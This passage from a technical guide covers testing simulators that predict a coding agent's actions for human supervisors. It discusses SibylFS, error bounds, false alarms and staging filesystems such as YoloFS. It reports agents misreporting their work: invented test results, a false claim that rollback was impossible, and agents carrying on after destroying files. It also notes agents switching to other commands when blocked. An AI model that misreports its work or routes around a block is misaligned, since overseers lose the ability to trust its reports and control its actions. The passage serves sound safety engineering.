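The paper doesn't give the number of runs or calls in the replay. The percentages would fit a replay of all 3,220 variations, which would mean about 90 runs had a wrong trace and 22 had wrong side effects. The team used real services only "where supported", so the replay gives no evidence about the simulator for calls that had no real counterpart. The paper doesn't list those calls.

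The side-effect score matters more for an action simulator because the replay supplies the tools, their order and their arguments. The simulator can hardly get those wrong unless it fails on a call that worked on the real system and the run stops early. That may be why four of the measures have exactly the same value.

Even the 99.32% probably overstates how well the simulator would predict an agent's actions. Liu and colleagues kept a variation only if the correct workflow ran successfully in the simulator. About 38.5% passed in the first round, and the team regenerated the rest. Many failures presumably came from bad inputs, but some variations could have been dropped because the simulator was wrong. The replay also contains only correct workflows, so it doesn't test the malformed and mistaken calls that agents make, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to know about.

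The recordings may be incomplete. The team recorded the calls, their results and the final output, but the paper doesn't mention reading back the state of the real services. If a Salesforce rule changed a second record and the reply didn't include that change, the recording might not contain it either. A builder can fill these gaps by including calls that agents got wrong and by reading the service's records after each call.

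### When several results are correct

Filesystems often allow several correct results for the same action, but a simple differential test accepts only one. If a program tries to rename a file onto a folder that isn't empty, it may get any of three errors, depending on which check the filesystem's code performs first. A read may return fewer bytes than the program requested, and a directory listing may come in any order. An adapter's prediction can therefore differ from the real system's result even when both are correct.

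In *SibylFS*, Ridge, Sheets and colleagues (2015) tested filesystems against a formal model, a mathematical description of a filesystem that defines every result each call may have. They ran test scripts on a real filesystem and recorded each call and its reply. A checker then compared the recording with the model, keeping track of all the states the filesystem could be in. If none of those states allowed the next reply, the checker reported an error and continued as if it had received an allowed reply, so that one error didn't hide later ones.

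In one test of SSHFS, which lets a user open a remote machine's files as if they were local, a script renamed an empty folder onto a folder with a file in it. The model allows the errors "already exists" and "not empty" in this case, but SSHFS returned "operation not permitted", and the checker reported the mismatch.

The model has separate versions for POSIX, Linux, OS X (now macOS) and FreeBSD. Ridge and colleagues ran 21,070 test scripts on each of over 40 combinations of operating system, filesystem and settings. Running and checking the whole set takes less than five minutes. The checker rejected 9 of the 21,070 recordings on Linux 3.19 with its usual filesystems, and 34 on OS X. Most of the Linux rejections occurred because the tests ran in a restricted directory whose root behaves slightly differently from a real one.

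Those low numbers are weak evidence that the model is right in general, because the team had repeatedly revised it to fit what the tests showed. The serious deviations on other systems are more informative:

- On FreeBSD, opening a link to a folder with a certain combination of options returned an error, but also deleted the link and put a new file in its place.
- On OS X, four ordinary calls sent a program using the OpenZFS filesystem into an endless loop that nobody could kill.
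- posixovl, an overlay that adds Unix features to simpler disks, lost track of hard links during some renames. An empty disk could end up with no free space.
- An older OpenZFS release on Ubuntu did not move to the end of a file before appending, which could destroy existing data.

Almost any adapter could mishandle the FreeBSD error. POSIX requires a failed call to change nothing, so a developer would reasonably write the adapter to assume this, and it would miss the loss of the link.

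A builder can use this idea without writing a complete formal model. For an action with several possible results, the simulator predicts a set of outcomes, and the test passes if the real outcome is in the set. For the three background processes that each write a letter to one pipe, the set contains six outcomes. But a simulator that always predicted "anything may happen" would pass every test, so the tester should also report how many outcomes the predictions allow, or whether all of those outcomes have the same harmful effects.

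SibylFS doesn't model free disk space or crashes, and its tests don't make calls overlap inside the kernel. The tests also largely leave out timestamps, which Giugliano's thesis (2018) added to the specification. *SibylFuzzer* (2017), an MIT thesis, used the model to build a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test inputs. The original SibylFS has changed little since 2015, according to MIT's lecture notes, *SibylFS*, so a builder would have to update it for current systems.

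### Choosing the cases

Nobody can test every possible path, so Ridge and colleagues sorted paths into classes that they expected to behave alike. They used criteria such as whether the path ends in a slash, whether it passes through a link, and whether it leads to a file, a folder, a link or nothing. For renaming, they also considered whether the two paths name the same file and whether one lies inside the other. They then wrote at least one test for every combination that can occur, which gave about 2,500 scripts for renaming alone, compared with around 50 tests in the standard POSIX suite.

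Listing the combinations also exposed gaps. For example, the first version of the suite had no test for reaching a missing file inside a missing folder. But a class may contain exceptions that nobody thought of. Ridge and colleagues treat `f1` and `.snapshot` as equivalent names, but acknowledge that some filesystem might give `.snapshot` a special meaning. A file named `-rf` is a known exception for shell commands.

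The tests cover 98% of the lines in the model, so few of its rules went untested. But line coverage can't detect behaviour of the real system that the model leaves out.

Tests of single commands also miss errors in the shadow state, because these appear only after earlier changes. A test program can run random sequences that create, link, rename, write and delete files, and compare the two systems after each step. If they first differ at step 40, the program can try removing the earlier steps one at a time, leaving each one out if the mismatch still occurs. The shortened sequence might have only three commands, such as creating a hard link, editing the file under one name and reading it under the other.

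Generated commands mostly succeed, as the 700 scripts in Imgrund and colleagues' test did. The tester therefore has to cause failures deliberately, for example by filling the disk, removing a permission or cutting a connection halfway through. Liu and colleagues aimed to cover both outcomes of every condition, loops that run zero, one or several times, and error handlers with and without an error. They injected a tool failure into 264 of their 3,220 variations.

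Random samples also contain too few destructive actions. If one action in 500 deletes something important, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. Force pushes, recursive deletions and dropped tables need a separate group of tests with its own score.

Tests should also cover every version the adapter is meant to support. In the SibylFS tests, Linux's version of HFS+, an older Mac filesystem, rejected every permission change on one Ubuntu release but not on a slightly later Debian one. An adapter that supports three Linux releases and two shells has six combinations to test. On any other combination, the adapter should warn the supervisor that the predictions are untested.

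### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a simulator predicts 300 actions and gets all of them right. Let $p$ be its true failure rate on actions of this kind. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

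A simulator that mispredicts exactly 1% of actions would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that takes 200 such actions a day would get two wrong predictions a day on average.

For other numbers of tests, $3/n$ is a good approximation:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
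| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to actions like those tested. If all 300 were file copies and renames, it doesn't cover `git` commands. If 12 of the 300 were destructive, the bound for destructive actions is based on those 12 tests alone and is 22%.

Tests often aren't independent either. If a generator makes 300 commands from 10 templates by changing the file names, and the simulator handles every command from a template the same way, the 300 commands count as about 10 tests and the bound rises to 26%. The same problem arises when a developer fixes the errors a test found and the same 300 cases then pass. Those cases show that the fixes work, but the developer needs 300 new ones to claim the 1% bound.

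### What to rerun after an update

An update to either side can make old test results invalid. If the full set is as quick as the SibylFS one, the simplest policy is to rerun everything. For slower tests, the builder can choose by what changed:

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| the adapter's code or rules | all of its tests, and any sequences that combine it with other adapters |
| the shell, Git or another program | every test that uses that program |
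| the kernel or filesystem | all filesystem tests |
| a cloud service | a small set every day, because the provider may change the service without notice |
| the language model or prompt in a learned simulator | everything |
| a normalisation rule | the comparison of all saved results, and the tests with deliberate errors |

The builder should save the real system's results with the version of every program used. After an update, comparing the new results with the saved ones shows what changed in the real system, without involving the simulator. If `du -A` used to fail and now works, the adapter's rule for `du` needs to change, even if no adapter test covers that option.

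### Comparing predictions with outcomes in use

Once agents use the simulator, its prediction for every approved action can also be compared with the real outcome. These comparisons cover the commands that agents run on real data, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

Recording the outcome is harder than in a test because other people are changing the same system. Comparing the disk before and after would attribute a colleague's edits to the agent, so the recorder should trace the action's own processes instead. For databases, it can use the log of changes made by the agent's connection. If a version number that the harness stores for conditional actions had changed by the time the action ran, a mismatch between the prediction and the outcome may come from the delay rather than the adapter.

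A blocked action never runs, so the simulator's prediction can't be checked against a real outcome. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions. The supervisor approves 950 of them, and the simulator's predictions are right for 940 of those. The supervisor blocks the other 50 because the simulator predicts a harmful effect, but in 20 of these cases it is a phantom effect, one the action would not have caused.

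| | Actions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| approved, so the outcome is known | 950 | 940 (98.9%) |
| blocked, so the outcome is unknown | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| all | 1,000 | 970 (97.0%) |

The log would show 98.9% accuracy and omit the 20 needless refusals. A developer who corrected the adapter using only this log would fix missed effects but not the phantom effects that cause refusals. Over time, the simulator could block more and more harmless work while its measured accuracy rose.

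To find these errors, the builder can run a random sample of blocked actions, each on a disposable copy of the state it would have started from. This works for files and for databases that support branches, provided the copy cannot reach the outside network. The builder cannot safely get the real outcome of a blocked payment or email, and so should publish the number of such actions next to the accuracy figure instead of assuming the predictions were right.

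## What happens when a prediction is wrong

A supervisor who relies on a wrong prediction may approve a harmful action or block a harmless one. The agent relies on predictions too, and if it plans its next steps around a change that never happened, those steps can do unforeseen damage.

### Nine right alarms out of 59

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The simulator flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It catches nine harmful actions and misses one. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless actions, so the supervisor gets about 59 alarms, nine of which are correct.

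More generally, let $h$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that do. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%.$$

Changing one number at a time gives these averages:

| Case | Alarms per 1,000 actions | Alarms that are right | Harmful actions cleared |
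|---|---|---|---|
| the example above | 58.5 | 15% | 1 |
| the simulator catches 99% of harmful actions | 59.4 | 17% | 0.1 |
| the simulator flags 1% of harmless actions | 18.9 | 48% | 1 |
| only one action in 1,000 is harmful | 50.9 | 2% | 0.1 |

Flagging fewer harmless actions cuts the supervisor's workload by two-thirds, while catching more harmful ones barely changes it. A false alarm can come from predicting an effect that would not happen, or from a correct prediction, such as the deletion of a folder that the user wanted to delete.

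If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the supervisor in the first case spends almost two hours a day checking alarms for 1,000 daily actions. That may be worthwhile to stop nine harmful actions, but only if the supervisor keeps reading the alarms. Someone who has seen 50 needless alarms may start approving a third of all alarms unread. If that lets through three of the nine harmful actions, four of the ten go ahead, including the one the simulator missed.

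Zhong and colleagues found that user approval played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command that gave the user little information about its effects. One user of Cursor, an AI code editor, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. False alarms can therefore lead to the same losses as missed effects by giving people a reason to turn off the protection.

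Blocking an action can also lead the agent to try another way of doing the same thing. Some of the reports describe how an agent that can't read a file with its built-in tool can use `cat` instead. If a simulator wrongly blocks an ordinary command, the agent may try a less common one, which the simulator may predict less accurately.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, appears to have destroyed a user's files after assuming that one command had worked. The user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, was experimenting with the tool and isn't a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. No simulator was involved, so the agent had only its own expectation of what each command would do.

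Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents into a new subfolder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July and links to Gupta's report and a transcript on GitHub. Gupta has since deleted the report, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. Vanlightly read the transcript and describes the commands in *Remediation*. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives Gupta's analysis.

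| What the agent did | What the accounts report | What somebody inferred |
|---|---|---|
| ran `mkdir` to create the new folder | Gupta later couldn't find the folder | `mkdir` had failed |
| moved the files there one at a time | the agent issued the move commands | each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before |
| listed the old folder | the listing contained no files | the agent concluded that the move had worked |
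| tried to undo the move | it couldn't find the files | the files were lost for good |

The inference about overwriting is plausible but depends on which command ran. In PowerShell, one of two common Windows shells, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the target folder doesn't exist, `Move-Item` gives the first file the folder's name and then displays an error because a file with that name already exists. The remaining files should then stay where they were, which doesn't fit the empty folder. The older Command Prompt has its own `move` command, which, according to Microsoft, requests confirmation before overwriting a file, except in a batch script or when a setting turns confirmation off. The AI Incident Database calls the transcript a PowerShell conversation, but a harness can pass commands to a different shell from the one the user sees. Neither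 Vanlightly nor WinBuzzer establishes which command ran.

On Linux the same mistake needs no special settings, because `mv` normally overwrites without asking. Here an agent moves three files to `new`, which it believes is a folder:

| Command | If `new` is a folder | If `new` doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt new` | `a.txt` is in the folder | `a.txt` is now a file called `new` |
| `mv b.txt new` | `b.txt` is in the folder | `b.txt` has replaced it, and the text of `a.txt` is gone |
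| `mv c.txt new` | `c.txt` is in the folder | only the text of `c.txt` is left |
| `ls *.txt` | no matching files | no matching files |

All three moves print nothing and return exit code 0 in both columns. The final `ls` also gives the same result, so an agent that checks only the old folder can't tell a successful move from the loss of two files. Listing `new` would reveal the difference. Writing `mv a.txt new/`, with a trailing slash, would prevent the loss, because the command then fails unless `new` is a folder.

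Gupta blames the lack of a check after `mkdir`. If the harness had stored the expected effect, "a new folder exists", and compared it with the disk, it could have stopped the agent before the first move. The check takes a few milliseconds and doesn't need a simulator that models `move`.

The agent told Gupta that it had lost his data and that the failure was irreversible, but that isn't good evidence that the files were beyond recovery. In the same month, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that a rollback was impossible. ITPro reports that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

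### One error in 50 steps

Even a small error rate adds up over a long session. If each prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

If a simulator gets 1% of steps wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong prediction over 200 steps is 87%. To keep that chance below 5% over 50 steps, the error rate has to be about 0.1% per step.

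The number of later steps that build on an error matters at least as much. Suppose the agent never notices an error, so that every step after it starts from a false picture. Averaged over all sessions, the number of such steps is

$$50 - \sum_{k=0}^{49} 0.99^k \approx 10.5.$$

An error rate of 1% can cause about a fifth of all steps to start from an incorrect predicted state. If the harness compares the predicted state with the real system every ten steps and corrects any difference, the average number of such steps falls to 2.2. Doing this after every step reduces the average to zero if each check covers everything the next step depends on.

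Real errors aren't independent. If they come in batches of five, only about 10% of sessions contain any at the same average error rate, but those sessions go badly wrong. Learned simulators also tend to predict success, so an agent that relies on one will more often believe that a failed step worked than that a successful one failed.

### An unconfirmed report about staged changes

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a different mismatch between what an agent reported and what was on disk. Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent, and it shows proposed changes for the user to accept. The user reports clicking "Accept all" on changes to seven files, two of them new. The agent then said that the work was finished and included output from passing tests. When the user searched the disk, neither new file was there, and Git had no commits that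 matched the work.

This is one user's unconfirmed account. The user reports that none of the changes existed on disk, but later quotes the agent as saying that the user had confirmed changes in `types.ts`, one of the seven files. The searches for the new files suppressed error messages, so they wouldn't have revealed a folder that the user lacked permission to read. The error log in the post comes from an earlier turn that ran out of output tokens, so it doesn't record the failure.

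When the user showed it these findings, the agent said that it had treated a "shadow filesystem" as the real one and had made up the test results. A language model can write a convincing explanation whatever the cause was, so this isn't evidence of what went wrong. The explanation also concerns tests that the agent ran before the user clicked "Accept all", so it can't explain the main fault, which is that the files were missing afterwards.

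Whatever happened in this case, developers of simulators that stage changes should guard against this failure. The commit step can return a list of the files it wrote and the files it failed to write. A program outside the agent can then read those files from the disk, and the harness can block the task from being marked complete until they match the list. The user asks Google for similar checks.

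### How often agents notice

Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports show more broadly what agents do after they damage files. Most of these agents had no simulator and relied only on command output, so the figures don't measure how often simulators are wrong.

The agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of the reports where its reaction was known. In one of these, it said that no problems had occurred just after it erased a file. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false claims in the other 11%, such as invented test results or recovery steps. The 40% of losses that nobody could fully undo were total in 23% of the reports and partial in 17%.

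These are percentages of public complaints, which Zhong and colleagues collected from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 290 complaints, 205 are GitHub issues. People are more likely to complain about a permanent loss than about a file they restored in a minute. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes, and 100 of them cause permanent loss. If users report 20% of the permanent losses and about 3% of the other mistakes, there will be 20 reports of permanent loss and 30 of other mistakes. Permanent losses will then make up 40% of the reports, although they are 10% of the mistakes.

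The same bias probably inflates the 68%, because users have nothing to report when an agent notices and repairs its mistake. Harm that no one notices rarely gets into the sample, which would push the figure the other way. A language model labelled most of the reports, although Zhong and colleagues checked the labels by hand.

In 27 reports, the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, forgot to quote the name, and deleted the user's home directory. A simulator would help here because the predicted effects would differ sharply from what the agent intended. In 76 reports, however, the model was pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. The prediction would then match the agent's plan exactly, and the agent would go ahead. Only a supervisor who compares the prediction with the user's request could catch the error.

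### Accurate reports that an agent misjudged

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether an agent would correct its own mistakes if it could see them. They built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages every change until the user commits it. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, modified or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit changes.

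The test had 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes), had a hidden destructive effect. Some commands ran a readable script, some went through a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts, and three ran a compiled program without its source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its instructions did not tell it to look for damage.

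Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot in 8 of the 11. For example, when the linter deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for a linter and restored the snapshot. The eight tasks included two of the three with compiled programs, where the agent judged the effects without being able to read the code.

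In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the destructive changes and accepted them:

| Task | What the command did | How the agent interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| deploy the project | copied the source to `staging/`, then deleted `src/` | normal for a deployment |
| install dependencies | replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults | safe and expected for an installation |
| fix the configuration | reset `config.json` and `settings.yaml` | expected corrections |

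The reports were accurate in all three cases, because YoloFS records changes that took place in the staged files. Higher fidelity therefore couldn't have helped. In the first task, the agent mentioned that the command had deleted `src/`, but it was wrong about what the user wanted, which a list of effects doesn't include. A rule that warns whenever a command destroys the last copy of a file might not have helped either, since a copy of the source was in `staging/`.

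Zhong and colleagues count YoloFS as having prevented harm to the real files in all 11 tasks, because the three accepted changes were still waiting for the user's decision. But no user made that decision in the test. Someone who had asked for a deployment might well approve deleting `src/` for the same reason the agent did.

Eleven tasks is also a small sample, and eight successes is consistent with a true success rate from about 39% to 94%. All 11 commands were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would undo a harmless change. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. In a real project, a deleted source file could be one entry in a list with thousands of build products.

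### Agents that ignore the simulator

An accurate prediction is also useless if the agent doesn't look at it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator as an optional tool. At each step, the model could try an action in the simulator or perform it for real.

The tasks were navigation, robot control, questions about images, and games such as Sokoban, where the player can push a box into a corner and never get it out. For the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. A video model generated the predictions for the image questions, so those could be wrong.

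Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. On the image questions, every model outside the Llama family used the simulator in fewer than 10% of cases. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. When models used it, they misused the result about 15% of the time. Having the simulator sometimes lowered performance, by up to 5%. Except for the GPT-5 family, most models did slightly worse on average in the acting tasks when they had the simulator.

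Qian and colleagues trace the problems to how the models chose what to simulate, interpreted the result and acted on it. A model might simulate only one option, or overrule the simulation because it was confident in its own reasoning. A supervisor can fail in similar ways, by asking about the wrong action or disregarding the answer.

None of this involved files or shell commands, and the models are now old (GPT-5, for example, is more than a year old), so the finding may not hold for an agent built today. It also contrasts with the gains from Gecko, which made the model rehearse before the real run, and with YoloFS, which gave the agent a list of changes after every command without being asked. A builder would do well to have the harness run the simulator automatically for any action that can change something, so the agent never has to decide whether to consult it. But that solves only part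 of the problem, because Qian and colleagues also saw inconsistent results when they required the models to simulate each action first.

The harness should also keep predictions apart from real results. Qian and colleagues' set-up adds both to the same history and labels each one. If a later summary of a long session drops the labels, the agent may treat a simulated folder as real. The harness can avoid this by replacing each prediction with the real outcome once the action runs, and deleting predictions for actions the agent decided against.

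### Responding to a doubtful prediction

There are often signs that a simulator's prediction may be wrong, such as a command the simulator has no rule for or disagreement among several predictions from a language model. The agent and its supervisor then have several options, most of which work much better for files than for emails or payments.

Reporting "unknown" is the simplest option, but it protects nothing unless the harness has a rule for it. A reasonable rule is to let the agent read files when effects are unknown and to hold any action that could delete data or contact an outside system. Each "unknown" could be a false alarm, so if the harness asks a person every time, the supervisor will soon face 59 alarms again.

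Staging avoids much of this problem because nobody has to approve or reject an action until its real changes are visible. The harness can also hold an outgoing email for review, as Cordon does with its outbox.

Staging can't protect a secret once an agent has read it. Discarding the staged files won't remove a password from the agent's context or from the company that runs the model. YoloFS therefore pauses a program that tries to read a protected file and asks the user whether to allow that operation on that path. If nobody answers in time, it blocks the read. The answer can also be saved as a rule for the path, which then applies to any command that tries to read it.

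Asking about particular paths may also reduce the number of questions. On 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code with YoloFS asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task and completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 0.9 questions and 98% without YoloFS. The test program answered yes to every question, so the test did not measure how well people would answer.

Asking a person makes most sense when the loss would be large. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes, a wrong action would cost 600 minutes of repair work, and the reviewer spots half of the harmful actions. Then asking pays off if the chance of harm is above

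$$\frac{2}{0.5 \times 600} \approx 0.7\%.$$

If an action's damage would take 10 minutes to repair, the threshold is 40%, so the harness might as well let the agent proceed and fix any damage afterwards. When nobody can repair the damage, repair time doesn't limit the loss, and the threshold may be close to zero.

Limiting the scope of an agent's actions contains the damage from a wrong prediction, even when nobody knows what the error is. The harness can give the agent access to one folder, cap refunds at 50 euros or let it email only people inside the company. These limits must be outside the agent's control, and damage within them may still be permanent.

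After the action runs, the harness can compare the real effects with the predicted ones. A mismatch justifies stopping if an unpredicted effect deletes, overwrites or sends something, or if an effect that later steps need, such as Gupta's folder, is missing. Stopping for every difference would bring back the false alarms, because harmless details such as temporary folders often differ. After stopping, the harness should read the real state again and discard every prediction that depended on the wrong one.

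When an effect is irreversible, comparing the prediction with the actual result comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent a repeat. If an agent has to email 500 customers, the harness can have it send one message and check what arrived before sending the other 499. A single large payment has no smaller first step unless the builder creates one.

The last option is to restore an earlier state. Running the commands in reverse often isn't enough. If three files have overwritten one another under the name `new`, moving `new` back recovers only one of them. Vanlightly recommends preparing for recovery by writing a log entry before each change and keeping older versions of the data and read-only backups. He doubts that the agent should do the repair, because it will be working from the same false picture that caused the damage. Lemkin's case supports this, since he would have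 lost his data if he had believed the agent. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes after a restore, so the user can find out what went wrong.

| Response | A changed or deleted file | An email, a payment or a leaked password |
|---|---|---|
| report "unknown" | helps if a rule holds the action | helps if a rule holds the action |
| stage the change | prevents harm until the commit | can hold a message or payment, but can't take back a secret the agent has read |
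| ask a person first | works if the person judges correctly | works if the person judges correctly |
| limit the scope | makes the loss smaller | makes the loss smaller, but it is still permanent |
| compare and stop | prevents further damage | too late for the first effect |
| restore | works if a good copy exists | fails |

Sometimes the harness can't compare the prediction with the outcome because the outcome is unknown. If a payment request times out, for example, the charge may or may not have gone through. The agent may treat the timeout as a failure and try again, which could charge the customer twice, so the harness should look up the payment first. Some payment companies, including Stripe, also let the sender attach a unique key to each request and ignore a second request with the same key, which makes a retry safe even if the first charge succeeded.
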